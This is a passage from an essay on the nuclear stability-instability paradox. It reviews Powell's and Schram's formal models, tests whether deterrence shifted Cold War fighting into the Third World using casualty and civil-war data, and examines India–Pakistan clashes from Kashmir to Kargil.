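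How much force the challenger uses also depends on which side has more resolve. *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), the Saltzman Institute's announcement of a lecture by Powell at Columbia University, summarizes the results.

- **The challenger has more resolve.** It adds force until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra nuclear risk.
- **The defender has more resolve.** The challenger limits its force to keep the crisis fairly stable. The defender then cannot push the risk beyond what the challenger will bear.
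- **Nobody is sure who has more resolve.** The challenger may use a great deal of force, and both sides may run a high risk of losing control.

A weak but determined state has the most to gain from nuclear weapons. If there is no danger of escalation, a stronger defender can use its whole army and win. The danger of escalation lets the weak state "transform a contest of strength into one of resolve", in Powell's words, quoted by Bailo and Goldsmith. By contrast, a strong challenger that cares little about the dispute uses less force as the balance becomes less stable, and above some level of danger it doesn't attack at all.

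Bailo and Goldsmith used this logic to make predictions for pairs of rivals. The table gives their reading of the model, not hypotheses Powell stated. Each entry compares the conventional conflict expected between two nuclear rivals with what the same two states would have had without nuclear weapons.

| | Both have low resolve | Both have high resolve | One has more resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar military power** | Less conflict | The same or less | The same or more |
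| **Unequal military power** | Less conflict | The same or more | More conflict |

On this reading, the paradox should appear most clearly where both power and resolve are unequal, and not at all where neither side cares much. Snyder made a different comparison. Resolve is also hard to observe, and it is circular to call a state resolute because it attacked and then explain the attack by its resolve. Bailo and Goldsmith try to avoid this by judging resolve from the general history of a dispute and from accounts written before the rivals had nuclear weapons. The statistical tests of their predictions depend on those judgements.

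Later work has looked for ways to avoid the trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional success. Among other things, the challenger needs a military option that can work without exceeding the limit it is trying to keep on escalation. Such an option would let it apply pressure without raising the nuclear risk in proportion, although its opponent would also have to recognize the limit.

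### Schram: long wars are the dangerous ones

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) questions Powell's assumption that more force always means more risk. A faulty warning or a misread map could lead to disaster on any day of a war, so a longer war brings more danger. Over time, the armies may also attack each other's communications and unintentionally threaten each other's ability to retaliate. Evenly matched armies usually fight for longer than unequal ones, so a larger force that makes the war one-sided could reduce the nuclear danger by ending the war quickly.

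In the model, the defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which fixes its chance p of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender whether to fight. Let n be the rate at which a war produces accidental nuclear escalation, and let α govern how fast wars end by conventional means. Once the two sides are fighting, the chance of a nuclear exchange is

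n × p(1 − p) / (α + n × p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when each side has an even chance of winning. With the values Schram uses in one illustration, α = 0.1 and n = 0.04, a war between evenly matched sides has about a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to about 3.5%.

To deter a challenge, the defender must be strong enough to be willing to fight, and strong enough that the challenger would rather not. Write v for the value of the prize, c for the running cost of the war and N for the cost of a nuclear exchange, with D for the defender and C for the challenger. The two conditions are

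p ≥ 1 − αv_D / (c_D + nN_D), so that the defender will fight, and

p ≥ αv_C / (c_C + nN_C), so that the challenger prefers peace.

A higher nuclear risk n frightens the challenger more, but it also frightens the defender more, so its effect on deterrence depends on which condition is harder to meet.

With another set of Schram's values (α = 0.2, c_D = 6, c_C = 1.5, N_D = 40, N_C = 30), raising n from 0.001 to 0.03 can lower or raise the chance of victory that the defender needs. If the prize matters a good deal to both sides, say v_D = 20 and v_C = 6, that chance falls from about 78% to 50%, because nuclear risk partly substitutes for military strength. If the prize matters less to both, say v_D = 10 and v_C = 3, it rises from 67% to 72%, because the defender needs a stronger army to overcome its own reluctance to fight.

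Schram's example of a highly valued prize is West Germany, where nuclear risk let NATO keep smaller forces than it would otherwise have needed. The less valued prizes were mostly in Latin America, Africa and Asia. A challenger might act there because it expected the defender to decide that the place wasn't worth any nuclear risk. This gives a reason, missing from Snyder's two pages, for the permission claim to hold on the periphery.

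The model also implies that more nuclear risk means fewer wars overall. Deterrence prevents some wars, but others are avoided because the defender gives in. Both outcomes would count as peace in a tally of wars, even though the defender loses territory in the second.

Schram expects states that do fight to want a quick result, which may mean using less force or much more. The main historical example is Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union was defending the existing order. Moscow sent in 30,000 troops, surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution in eight days. Schram argues that Powell's model would predict restraint from a government worried about escalation, whereas a wish to finish before the West could get involved would explain the size of the invasion. But the Soviet Union also had political reasons to crush the revolt quickly, so the case illustrates Schram's model but is not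 a strong test of it.

Schram makes a further objection to Powell in an online appendix, *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025). In Powell's model, the defender can raise the nuclear risk openly and credibly without affecting its chance of winning, much as a government might raise its alert level. But a government could pretend to have raised its alert level. Troop movements are easier to see and harder to fake, and they also change the conventional balance.

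Schram's model assumes that only the defender can arm, and Schram acknowledges that some results may fail if the challenger can too. The model also doesn't allow for large, rapid opening attacks that are more dangerous because they leave less time to think.

Schram's account also excludes disputes over national survival, where it would contradict Kapur's. Schram considers a one-sided war relatively safe because it ends soon, while Kapur considers a strong army's rapid advance into a weaker nuclear state the most dangerous war of all, since the loser may prefer nuclear use to defeat. Both could be right if the first war is over a border province and the second is an advance on the capital. But an army that takes a province quickly may keep advancing, and its enemy has to guess whether it will.

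### What has to be true

The red-line model requires a dissatisfied state with a good chance of winning a conventional war. Leaders on both sides must also believe that they can recognize a limit and keep to it under pressure. The limit need not be safe, since a mistaken belief that it is safe would lead to the same war. Finally, fear of nuclear war must have been holding the dissatisfied state back.

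The brinkmanship model applies only if the defender would be able and willing to hit back hard were there no nuclear danger. The defender must also believe that hitting back could lead to nuclear war, while the challenger must believe that its own first move will not. A defender that holds back because it lacks the troops or wants foreign sympathy is not evidence for the model.

Powell's version also requires leaders to weigh small changes in risk against changes in their chance of winning. Schram's requires the length of a war to matter more than its intensity. These are claims about how armies and governments behave, so mathematics cannot settle them.

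*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats "stability-instability" and "brinkmanship" as two of four models of a nuclear crisis, each of which applies in different circumstances. This would help explain why studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons affect the outcomes of crises, since they average over crises that work in different ways. Both models can predict more small wars after two rivals acquire the bomb, so an increase in such wars would not show which model applies. It would be more useful to know which side started the fighting, why the other held back, and which of them was trying to make the situation look more dangerous.

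## Did deterrence push the superpowers' wars into other countries?

The United States and the Soviet Union never openly went to war with each other during the Cold War, and there was little fighting in Europe, where their armies faced each other, between the late 1940s and 1991. Over the same years, wars in Asia, Africa and Latin America killed millions of people, and in many of them one or both superpowers supplied weapons, money or troops. According to the stability-instability paradox, the contest moved to these regions because nuclear weapons ruled out a war in Europe, but several of the worst wars began too early for this explanation to fit well.

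### The long peace and the killing fields

In his 1986 essay "The Long Peace," which popularized the phrase, the American historian John Lewis Gaddis tried to explain why the world had gone so long without a war between the great powers. He partly credited nuclear weapons, along with the simplicity of a world with two dominant powers and the satellites that let each watch the other. He acknowledged the period's long and destructive limited wars but did not focus on them. The idea of a long peace also suited the way scholars defined war. According to The Broker's *War's evolution*, researchers for many years treated war as something only states did, so a decline in wars between states looked like a move towards world peace.

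In *The Global Cold War* (2005), Odd Arne Westad treated the Third World as central to the Cold War. Westad argued that Washington and Moscow each saw its own society as the model for modern life and intervened abroad partly to prove it. Leaders in newly independent countries chose between the models, and their choices helped to bring the superpowers in. In *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018), Paul Thomas Chamberlin put the Cold War's death toll at more than fourteen million and described three waves of killing, first in East Asia, then in Southeast and South Asia, and finally in the Middle East and Afghanistan.

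Gaddis explains why the superpowers did not fight each other and Chamberlin shows where people died, so both can be right. Neither shows that the peace caused the killing. Regional governments also killed many of the people whose deaths Chamberlin describes, as in East Pakistan in 1971 and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, where superpower rivalry was at most part of the cause.

### How many people died?

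Five wars accounted for more than half of the world's battle deaths between 1946 and 2002, according to the Human Security Report (2005). They were the Chinese Civil War, Korea, Vietnam, the Iran–Iraq War and Afghanistan. The figures come from a dataset by Lacina and Gleditsch (2005), in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*. The dataset counts soldiers and civilians killed in the fighting, but not deaths from massacres, hunger or disease.

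Estimates of the deaths in a single war can differ by a factor of three or more. For Vietnam, Charles Hirschman and colleagues (1995) used a household survey, while Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2008) used surveys in which people reported how their siblings had died. The Vietnamese government also published its own count in 1995. For Afghanistan, Noor Ahmad Khalidi and Marek Sliwinski each estimated the deaths up to 1987. For Angola, the Polynational War Memorial's *Angolan Gvt vs UNITA Guerilla* includes only battle deaths, which are a small part of the total.

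| War | Outside forces and patrons | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Korea, 1950–53** | American-led UN army; Chinese army; Soviet arms and pilots | 2 to 3 million in most histories |
| **Vietnam, 1955–75** | American troops; Soviet and Chinese arms and advisers | Hirschman and colleagues: 1 million (1965–75 only). Vietnamese government: 3.1 million. Obermeyer and colleagues: 3.8 million |
| **Angola, 1975–2002** | Cuban and South African troops; Soviet and American arms | Polynational War Memorial: 112,569 in battle. Common estimates of all deaths: 500,000 or more |
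| **Afghanistan, 1978–89** | Soviet troops; American, Saudi and Pakistani aid to the rebels | Khalidi: 0.9 million. Sliwinski: 1.25 million |

Smaller countries also lost many people. A truth commission in Guatemala estimated that more than 200,000 people were killed or disappeared in the country's civil war, and the usual estimate for El Salvador is about 75,000.

War seems to have become less deadly over the period. The Human Security Report calculates that an average conflict killed more than 38,000 people in battle in 1950 and about 600 in 2002. Lacina and Gleditsch attribute the decline in battle deaths mainly to a drop in wars between states and in civil wars with foreign troops. Gohdes and Price (2013) dispute the trend in *First Things First*, which reanalysed the data with an allowance for uncertainty and reached conclusions that contradict those of the dataset's creators. Obermeyer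 and colleagues argued that wars had killed about three times as many people as such counts suggest, a claim that the dataset's website, *Battle Deaths Data*, discusses. The broad location of the deaths is much more certain than their number, since on any of these counts most people who died in the wars of the Cold War lived outside Europe and North America.

### The biggest wars came early

If mutual vulnerability made distant wars safer to wage, such wars should have become more frequent or larger after it began. De Gaulle thought in 1961 that each superpower could already destroy the other, while some later accounts date the start of mutual deterrence to 1968. Three of the five deadliest wars began before either date. China's civil war resumed in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic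 bombs, while the Soviet Union had a handful and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. In the dataset, the fighting in Vietnam begins in 1955, although American combat units did not arrive until 1965.

The other two are the Iran–Iraq War and the war in Afghanistan. The Iran–Iraq War began when Iraq invaded Iran, and both superpowers leaned towards Iraq for much of it. Afghanistan is therefore the only one of the five wars that began after parity and had the superpowers on opposite sides.

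The United States also interfered freely in other countries when it had little to fear from Soviet missiles. The CIA helped to overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Nuclear superiority was enough to let Washington intervene, so mutual vulnerability is not needed to explain later interventions of the same kind.

Korea provides one piece of evidence for the permission claim. In *Should We Fear This?*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby (2002) quotes a Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in the spring of 1950. Stalin reportedly said that the Americans were not inclined to intervene, and that the new Soviet atomic bomb had made them more reluctant. This is the logic of the paradox, stated by a leader years before the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability. But Stalin also gave other reasons, above all the communist victory in China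 in 1949, and the Americans did intervene, so the permission he thought he had did not exist.

The number of wars fits the permission claim better than their size does. According to *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells 2010), the number of ongoing civil wars rose steadily from the late 1950s to the early 1990s. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that the number of armed conflicts in Africa rose from the early 1950s until the second half of the 1970s and then levelled off. But the number of countries was growing too. Seventeen African states became independent in 1960 alone, and only an independent state can have a civil war in these datasets. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) found no trend in how often civil wars began. The number of ongoing wars rose because new ones started faster than old ones ended.

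The best case that deterrence permitted the superpowers' wars in other countries comes from the second half of the 1970s. After reaching nuclear parity, the Soviet Union flew Cuban troops and Soviet weapons to Angola and Ethiopia, and invaded Afghanistan. Some American critics of détente concluded at the time that parity had made Moscow bold. But the timing has simpler explanations. In Angola, three rival liberation movements had been fighting Portugal since the 1960s, and Tufts University's *Angola* traces the civil war back to that struggle, in which the movements also fought one another. A coup in Lisbon in 1974 ended Portuguese rule, and the war for control of the country began as the Portuguese left. The American Congress, tired of Vietnam, then voted to stop covert aid to Angola. Moscow would have had its opportunity there with a nuclear arsenal of almost any size, though parity may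 have made it easier to decide to intervene.

### Clients with plans of their own

Local leaders also invited the superpowers into their wars. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, use Soviet documents to trace how Kim Il-sung won Stalin's support for an invasion of South Korea. Kim first asked in March 1949, and Stalin refused. He asked again in January 1950, promising to take Seoul within days, and obtained Stalin's consent during a visit to Moscow in April. The Soviet Union armed and approved the attack, but the plan to unify Korea by force was Kim's. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, also wanted to unify the country by force, under his own government.

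Other clients gave their patrons even less say. The historian Piero Gleijeses found in *Conflicting Missions* (2002) that Fidel Castro decided to send Cuban troops to Angola in November 1975 without asking Moscow. Somalia had about 3,600 Soviet advisers in 1974, but in 1977 it invaded Ethiopia, which Moscow had begun to court. When the Soviet Union took Ethiopia's side, Somalia expelled the advisers and turned to Washington. Afghanistan's communist leaders asked repeatedly for Soviet troops in 1979, and the Politburo at first refused. When the troops came that December, they killed the president, Hafizullah Amin, who had himself asked for them.

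Kalyvas and Balcells consider "proxy war" a poor description of Soviet policy because it suggests rebels who pretended to be socialists to get weapons. Some did, but many leaders and activists believed in revolution. They trained in Soviet-funded camps and universities, read Mao Zedong and Che Guevara, and learned to build disciplined parties that could govern the countryside. Soviet support made such rebels much more effective, but didn't create their cause. Marxist rebels fought in only 33 of the 101 civil wars that began between 1944 and 1990.

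Local armies could also defeat a superpower. North Vietnam and its southern allies outlasted the Americans and won in 1975, and Afghan rebels outlasted the Soviet army, which left in 1989. Weapons from the other superpower helped in both wars, but the winners cared far more about the outcome than the foreign army did and were prepared to lose many more people for it.

### Did every place count?

Kenneth Waltz's 1964 article "The Stability of a Bipolar World" helps explain why two distant powers cared who governed Angola. Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several, first because it has "no peripheries". With several great powers, a conquest in a remote region may concern only some of them, as Japan's seizure of Manchuria did in 1931. With only two, each treats the other's gain as its own loss, wherever it happens.

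Waltz presented this as an advantage, because two powers that watch everything are less likely to let a danger grow until it causes a world war. They might overreact to minor events, but in a 1979 book he called overreaction a lesser evil than miscalculation, because at worst it would cost money for unnecessary arms and perhaps lead to limited wars. That may be an acceptable trade-off for the superpowers, but the limited wars would take place mostly in other countries.

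A superpower could care enough about Angola to send weapons but not enough to risk losing its own cities. Angola could therefore be worth contesting by Waltz's standard and still be peripheral for deterrence. Waltz explains why rivals would get involved in such places at all, which Snyder's argument does not. But his explanation depends on there being only two powers, and would apply even if neither had nuclear weapons.

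Waltz probably overstated the point. In the Iran–Iraq War the superpowers did not treat each other's gains as losses, and they paid little attention to many civil wars. But a belief like Waltz's, that a defeat anywhere would weaken a superpower's overall position, helps explain why American governments fought so long for South Vietnam.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

Deterrence may explain how the superpowers fought better than it explains where they fought. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea in MiG-15 jets with Chinese or North Korean markings. They had orders to avoid the front line and the sea, where the enemy might capture them, and for a time to speak Korean over the radio. American intelligence soon knew the pilots were Soviet, but the American government kept it secret. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2016), the political scientist Austin Carson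 argues that both governments hid the air war because publicity would have created pressure to widen it.

The superpowers therefore did fight each other directly, on a small scale and in secret. President Truman also refused to bomb Chinese bases across the border, and he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly calling for a wider war. Yet the Soviet Union could not have destroyed the United States in 1951. Both sides had other good reasons to be careful, including the memory of a world war that had ended six years earlier and the size of the Soviet army in Europe. If they could show so much restraint without mutual vulnerability, their restraint in later decades may not have depended on it either.

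The United States never invaded North Vietnam, largely because it feared that China would enter the war as it had in Korea. That fear had more to do with Chinese infantry than with nuclear weapons. It kept the ground war in South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, and the people there suffered as a result.

### After the rivalry ended

The end of the Cold War comes close to a natural experiment, because the superpowers' rivalry ended but Russia and the United States still had enough missiles to destroy each other. If this mutual vulnerability had been enough to produce proxy wars, they should have continued.

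Kalyvas and Balcells examined 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004, each with at least 1,000 deaths. They sorted the wars by how the two sides were armed in the first year. In an irregular war, the state has heavy weapons and the rebels are lightly armed guerrillas who avoid open battle. In a conventional war, both sides have artillery and armour. In what they call a symmetric nonconventional war, neither side has these weapons, and militias fight a state that has more or less collapsed. The yearly rates in this table are their totals divided by the length of each period.

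| Type of civil war | Began 1944–90 | Per year | Began 1991–2004 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irregular** | 67 | 1.4 | 12 | 0.9 |
| **Conventional** | 28 | 0.6 | 22 | 1.6 |
| **Symmetric nonconventional** | 6 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.9 |
| **All** | 101 | 2.1 | 46 | 3.3 |

Civil wars began more often after 1990 than before, partly because the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia set off many around 1991. Guerrilla wars, which the superpowers had done most to sustain, became rarer, and their share of civil wars fell from 66% to 26%. The change remained when Kalyvas and Balcells controlled for national income, mountainous terrain and ethnic conflict. They report that earlier studies had mostly found that the end of the Cold War had no effect on how likely civil wars were to begin. They explain the change by arguing that Soviet support had enabled rebels who were otherwise too weak to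 fight to survive against a stronger army. American and Soviet aid had also held up some very weak governments, especially in Africa, and several collapsed without it.

They also traced ten guerrilla wars still under way when the Cold War ended. Four ended as a direct result, in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique, where the two sides could no longer count on foreign money. The wars in Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia continued in a different form. The other three continued in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia, where Marxist rebels relied mainly on their own resources.

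On this evidence, superpower rivalry kept some wars alive and changed how people fought others, but a good many would have happened anyway. Later counts support this. SIPRI counted eight full-scale wars in Africa in 1988, near the end of the Cold War, and eight again in 1998. United Nations University's *Intrastate based armed conflicts*, which uses a lower threshold of 25 deaths, reports a fall from 50 civil conflicts in 1991 to 33 in 2013. The number of major civil wars rose from four in 2007 to eleven in 2014, before renewed open hostility between Russia and the West could have had much effect.

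### Permission and substitution

Besides Stalin's remark to Kim, the best support for the permission claim is a speech Khrushchev gave in January 1961. He divided wars into three kinds. He said communists should try to prevent a world war, which would be a nuclear catastrophe, and local wars between states, which might grow into one. But they would support "wars of national liberation", such as those in Algeria and Vietnam. He apparently thought that helping guerrillas carried little risk of nuclear war.

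The speech fits the outward version of the paradox much better than Snyder's own version. Snyder expected a stable nuclear balance to make conventional war between the blocs look safer, but Khrushchev still considered such a war too dangerous. He was answering Chinese complaints that he was timid, so he may have exaggerated how much he wanted to help revolutionaries.

The low risk of nuclear war on the periphery therefore seems to have been a real but secondary influence on the superpowers' interventions. It made intervention easier, as Schram's model would predict for places that neither side valued highly. But the risk was also low before mutual vulnerability, and the superpowers intervened then too. Nobody has shown that they would have stayed out of Angola or Afghanistan under a less stable nuclear balance.

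The evidence for the substitution claim is weaker. Kalyvas and Balcells give the common version, that the "impossibly high stakes" of a direct clash moved the Cold War's fighting to the developing world. This is substitution only if the superpowers were heading for a direct war and a war elsewhere replaced it. Berlin is the obvious place to look, but Reiter and Poast report that the archives contain no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, either under Stalin in 1948 or under Khrushchev. Soviet and East German leaders discussed refugees, the East German economy and closing the border, but not an attack, even as a contingency. The two most dangerous direct confrontations, over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, led to a teletype "hotline" between Washington and Moscow and a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but not to any proxy war that historians can identify as a substitute for direct fighting.

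Stalin did once describe something like substitution. In August 1950 he wrote to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, that the war in Korea was distracting the United States from Europe, which would give socialism there time to grow stronger and would delay a third world war. But the letter was partly an excuse, because Gottwald wanted to know why the Soviet delegate had missed the UN Security Council vote to defend South Korea, and Stalin was presenting the absence as a clever plan. Even if he meant it, he was describing an advantage of a war that Kim Il Sung had wanted for his own reasons.

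### Why did some places escape?

The superpowers' contest spread to the Third World, whatever the cause, but not to every disputed place. Western Europe is the clearest exception. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes how the United States visibly backed its guarantees there, by keeping thousands of soldiers on allied soil and by giving allies a part, through nuclear sharing, in the weapons that protected them.

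A nuclear power's promise to defend an ally may have done more to deter attacks than stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) tested whether nuclear powers deter attacks on friendly countries by forming formal alliances with them, stationing nuclear weapons there, or both. They identified 23 publicly known foreign deployments. In a plain-language summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), they call a nuclear-armed ally one of the best protections against attack, far better than an ordinary ally. Hosting nuclear weapons made no statistically detectable difference. However, nuclear powers may have sent weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the weapons look less useful than they were.

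Snyder feared that NATO's guarantee would lose its force once America became vulnerable. In a related test, the political scientist Kyungwon Suh used Cold War data to examine whether a superpower's allies were targeted less often when the superpower had a greater nuclear advantage over its rival. Suh found no evidence that they were, which suggests that the guarantee, if it worked, didn't depend on American nuclear superiority.

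Where troops are stationed also seems to matter. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) found that American forces on an ally's territory strengthened deterrence, while a larger share of forces nearby but outside that territory was associated with more deterrence failures. This may be because forces offshore can leave as well as intervene.

Scholars disagree about how many soldiers a security guarantee needs. Schelling thought a small tripwire force was enough. In his example, the 12,000 Western soldiers in West Berlin could not have held the city, but their deaths would have forced the allies to fight. Reiter and Poast reply that soldiers' deaths do not always lead to a bigger war. The United States withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing soldiers there in 1983 and 1993. An attacker may also hope to win before reinforcements arrive, leaving the defender with a conquest that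 would take too much fighting to reverse. And Moscow had no plan to invade West Berlin, so the city's survival is weak evidence that a tripwire deters attack.

Their main evidence is Korea. When Kim proposed an invasion in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there were up to 20,000 and put the South Korean army at 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans were left, and American officials called the remaining force a tripwire. In April 1950, Stalin approved a war that he said had to be "quick and speedy".

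More than the garrison changed between the two dates. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Chinese communists won the civil war in October. Reiter and Poast accept that the withdrawal has not been shown to be necessary or sufficient for the invasion. They also consider the rival theory that Stalin was encouraged by a January 1950 speech by Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a "smokescreen", which counts against that theory. By contrast, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism at home does commit a government to avenging even a small force.

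Large forces can also fail to deter. Half a million American soldiers in South Vietnam did not deter the North, which Reiter and Poast point out was willing to fight a long war and take heavy losses.

A guarantee also does not protect a country from its guarantor. The Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the West did nothing to stop it either time. The United States sent troops into the Dominican Republic in 1965. Fear of a wider war kept each superpower out of the other's sphere of influence, so the countries there had nobody to ask for help.

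Some places escaped the superpowers' wars because the rivals agreed not to fight over them. Antarctica was an easy case because nobody lived there, so there was no local faction to arm. In 1959 twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed a treaty that banned military activity on the continent, set aside territorial disputes and let each party inspect the others' bases.

Austria was a harder place for the superpowers to fight a proxy war, because it had a single government, no rebel army and no neighbour that needed its territory for a war. American, Soviet, British and French troops had occupied it since 1945. In 1955 the four governments signed a treaty to withdraw them, Austria declared itself permanently neutral, and the settlement lasted.

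Laos had none of these advantages. In 1962 fourteen governments, again including both superpowers, promised to respect its neutrality. But three armed factions shared power there, and North Vietnam kept thousands of troops in the country because it needed the east to move soldiers and supplies to the war in South Vietnam. The United States secretly armed Laotian fighters against these troops and dropped about two million tons of bombs on Laos by 1973. The superpowers had been able to agree about Laos, but North Vietnam had not given up its war, and the United States would not let it use the country unopposed.

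Non-alignment, or joining neither bloc, had mixed results. India took arms and aid from both sides and kept its independence. But Afghanistan, Cambodia, Congo, Ethiopia and Somalia all had wars in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, though they were among the 25 states at the first non-aligned summit, in Belgrade in 1961. Non-alignment gave a government room to bargain, but it did not stop a rival faction at home from finding a foreign patron. Afghanistan had bargained well for years, getting an airport at Kandahar from the Americans and, from the Soviets, a road tunnel under the Salang pass that Soviet troops used on their way to Kabul in 1979.

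## Have nuclear weapons made fighting between India and Pakistan more frequent?

India and Pakistan had fought three wars before they could use nuclear weapons against each other. Their history therefore allows a before-and-after comparison that the Cold War does not, because the United States and the Soviet Union were allies until shortly before they became nuclear rivals. India and Pakistan now clash more often than in the years just before they got the bomb, but they have not fought another full-scale war. This looks like the stability-instability paradox. However, they got the bomb at almost the same time as an uprising in Kashmir and the end of the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and those two events could explain much of the later violence.

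### Three wars without the bomb

When Britain left in 1947, it divided its Indian empire into Hindu-majority India and Muslim-majority Pakistan. Both claimed Kashmir, a mostly Muslim state with a Hindu ruler. Tribal fighters from Pakistan invaded Kashmir that October, and its ruler agreed to join India in return for military help. Ganguly writes in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* that Pakistan's civilian leaders had approved the campaign. The war left Kashmir divided between the two countries.

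In 1965 Pakistan secretly sent infiltrators into the Indian part of Kashmir. India sent its army across the ceasefire line to destroy the infiltrators' assembly points, then invaded Pakistani Punjab and reached the outskirts of Lahore. The third war, in 1971, grew out of a civil war in East Pakistan. India intervened, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. The two governments then agreed on a Line of Control in Kashmir, which is still the de facto border.

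Pakistan used irregular fighters in Kashmir twice before it had nuclear weapons. The long gap between full-scale wars also began before either country had a usable arsenal. Pakistan had lost more than half its population when East Pakistan became Bangladesh in 1971, and it faced a clearly stronger India, so it had good reasons to avoid another war. The best-known fighting of the next fifteen years began in 1984, when India seized the disputed Siachen Glacier.

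### The Kashmir uprising

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but according to Kapur, neither country could assemble nuclear weapons at short notice until the late 1980s. An insurgency broke out in Indian-held Kashmir in 1989. Kashmiris had their own grievances, since Indian governments had arrested elected officials, rigged elections and eroded the state's autonomy. Pakistan trained and armed the insurgents and helped them across the Line of Control, although it admitted only to moral and political support. The conflict has killed tens of thousands of people.

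Kapur argues that Pakistan's new nuclear arsenal made it bolder, because India could no longer safely answer with a full-scale invasion. Kapur's evidence includes a 2004 interview in which Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister from 1988 to 1990, said that Pakistan's ability to ward off a conventional attack "may have led to the conclusion" that a small insurgency could draw international attention to Kashmir. She added that senior officers were convinced that India "could not resort to conventional war".

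Bailo and Goldsmith think that Kapur makes too much of Bhutto's remarks. They argue that saying nuclear weapons deter an invasion is not the same as saying they encouraged aggression. They also point out that Bhutto was not in office when the insurgency began, which they date to 1987, or during the Kargil War. But they were criticizing a different statement, from a later article by Kapur. In the 2004 interview Bhutto did connect the bomb with the insurgency, and she was in office when Pakistan's support for it grew. Even so, she was recalling a decision made fifteen years earlier, and she hedged with "may have."

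Ganguly accepts that Pakistan grew more willing to provoke India as its arsenal developed, but doubts that the arsenal was the cause. The Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989, which freed Pakistani military resources just as Kashmiris were rebelling. Pakistan had backed Sikh separatists in Indian Punjab earlier in the 1980s. Once Pakistan had armed the jihadist groups in Kashmir, it may not have been able to control them all.

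The influence of nuclear weapons is easier to see in India's response to infiltration. The Indian defence analyst K. Subrahmanyam pointed out in 1993 that India had sent its army across the ceasefire line in response to infiltration in 1965, but in 1990 fought the infiltrators only on its own side. He credited this caution to nuclear weapons. The comparison is suggestive, but in 1990 India also had a large revolt to suppress at home, which invading Pakistan would not have ended.

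### Kargil, 1999

In May 1998 India carried out five nuclear tests, and Pakistan answered with six. The following February their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and promised to work to prevent conflict. At about the same time, Pakistani soldiers were crossing the Line of Control near the town of Kargil.

The soldiers came from four infantry battalions and two companies of commandos, though Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants. They occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, on heights overlooking a road that India needed to supply its troops. India discovered the intrusion in early May, when a patrol disappeared. A local commander first estimated at least 100 intruders, and by mid-May as many as 800.

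India increased its infantry in the sector from fewer than ten battalions in May to more than fifty by late July, and sent them uphill against artillery and machine guns, mostly above 15,000 feet. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting. On 26 May India began air strikes, but its pilots had orders not to cross the Line of Control, even though this left them more exposed to ground fire. Five days later Pakistan's foreign secretary said the country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory.

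By mid-June India had retaken two of the most important positions. On 4 July President Bill Clinton told Sharif that Pakistan had to withdraw unconditionally, and the fighting ended later that month. Nuclear weapons may have encouraged the operation, but it still failed. Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers, gained no territory and found almost no foreign support.

### Why did India stop at the line?

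Ganguly argues that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal kept India from widening the 1999 Kargil war, and his main evidence is a comparison with 1965. India invaded Pakistani Punjab in 1965 even though it was still recovering from its defeat by China in 1962, had a new and little-known prime minister, and faced a Pakistani air force with better, American-made jets. By 1999 India had a much stronger army, a confident nationalist government and at least two strike corps ready to cross the border in Punjab, yet it kept the war in the mountains around Kargil.

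In a 2008 article, Kapur instead quoted V. P. Malik, who led the Indian army during the war, as saying that India stayed behind the line mainly because its leaders wanted international support. Ganguly finds this implausible because the same government had defied world opinion a year earlier by testing nuclear weapons, and now faced an angry public and an election. Bailo and Goldsmith compare the two passages and conclude that the available evidence is not enough to settle the matter.

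The two explanations may be less opposed than they look. Kapur's 2005 article cited an interview with Malik to support the view that India was cautious at least partly because it was concerned about a Pakistani nuclear response. Foreign governments were also eager to stop the war partly because both sides had nuclear weapons, so the weapons were partly responsible for India's wish to please those governments. India was also winning by mid-June, so it had less reason to attack elsewhere.

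In 2017 the political scientist Christopher Watterson tested the red-line and brinkmanship models against Kargil and concluded that they are mutually exclusive. If he is right, writers who call both of them the stability-instability paradox are combining incompatible explanations.

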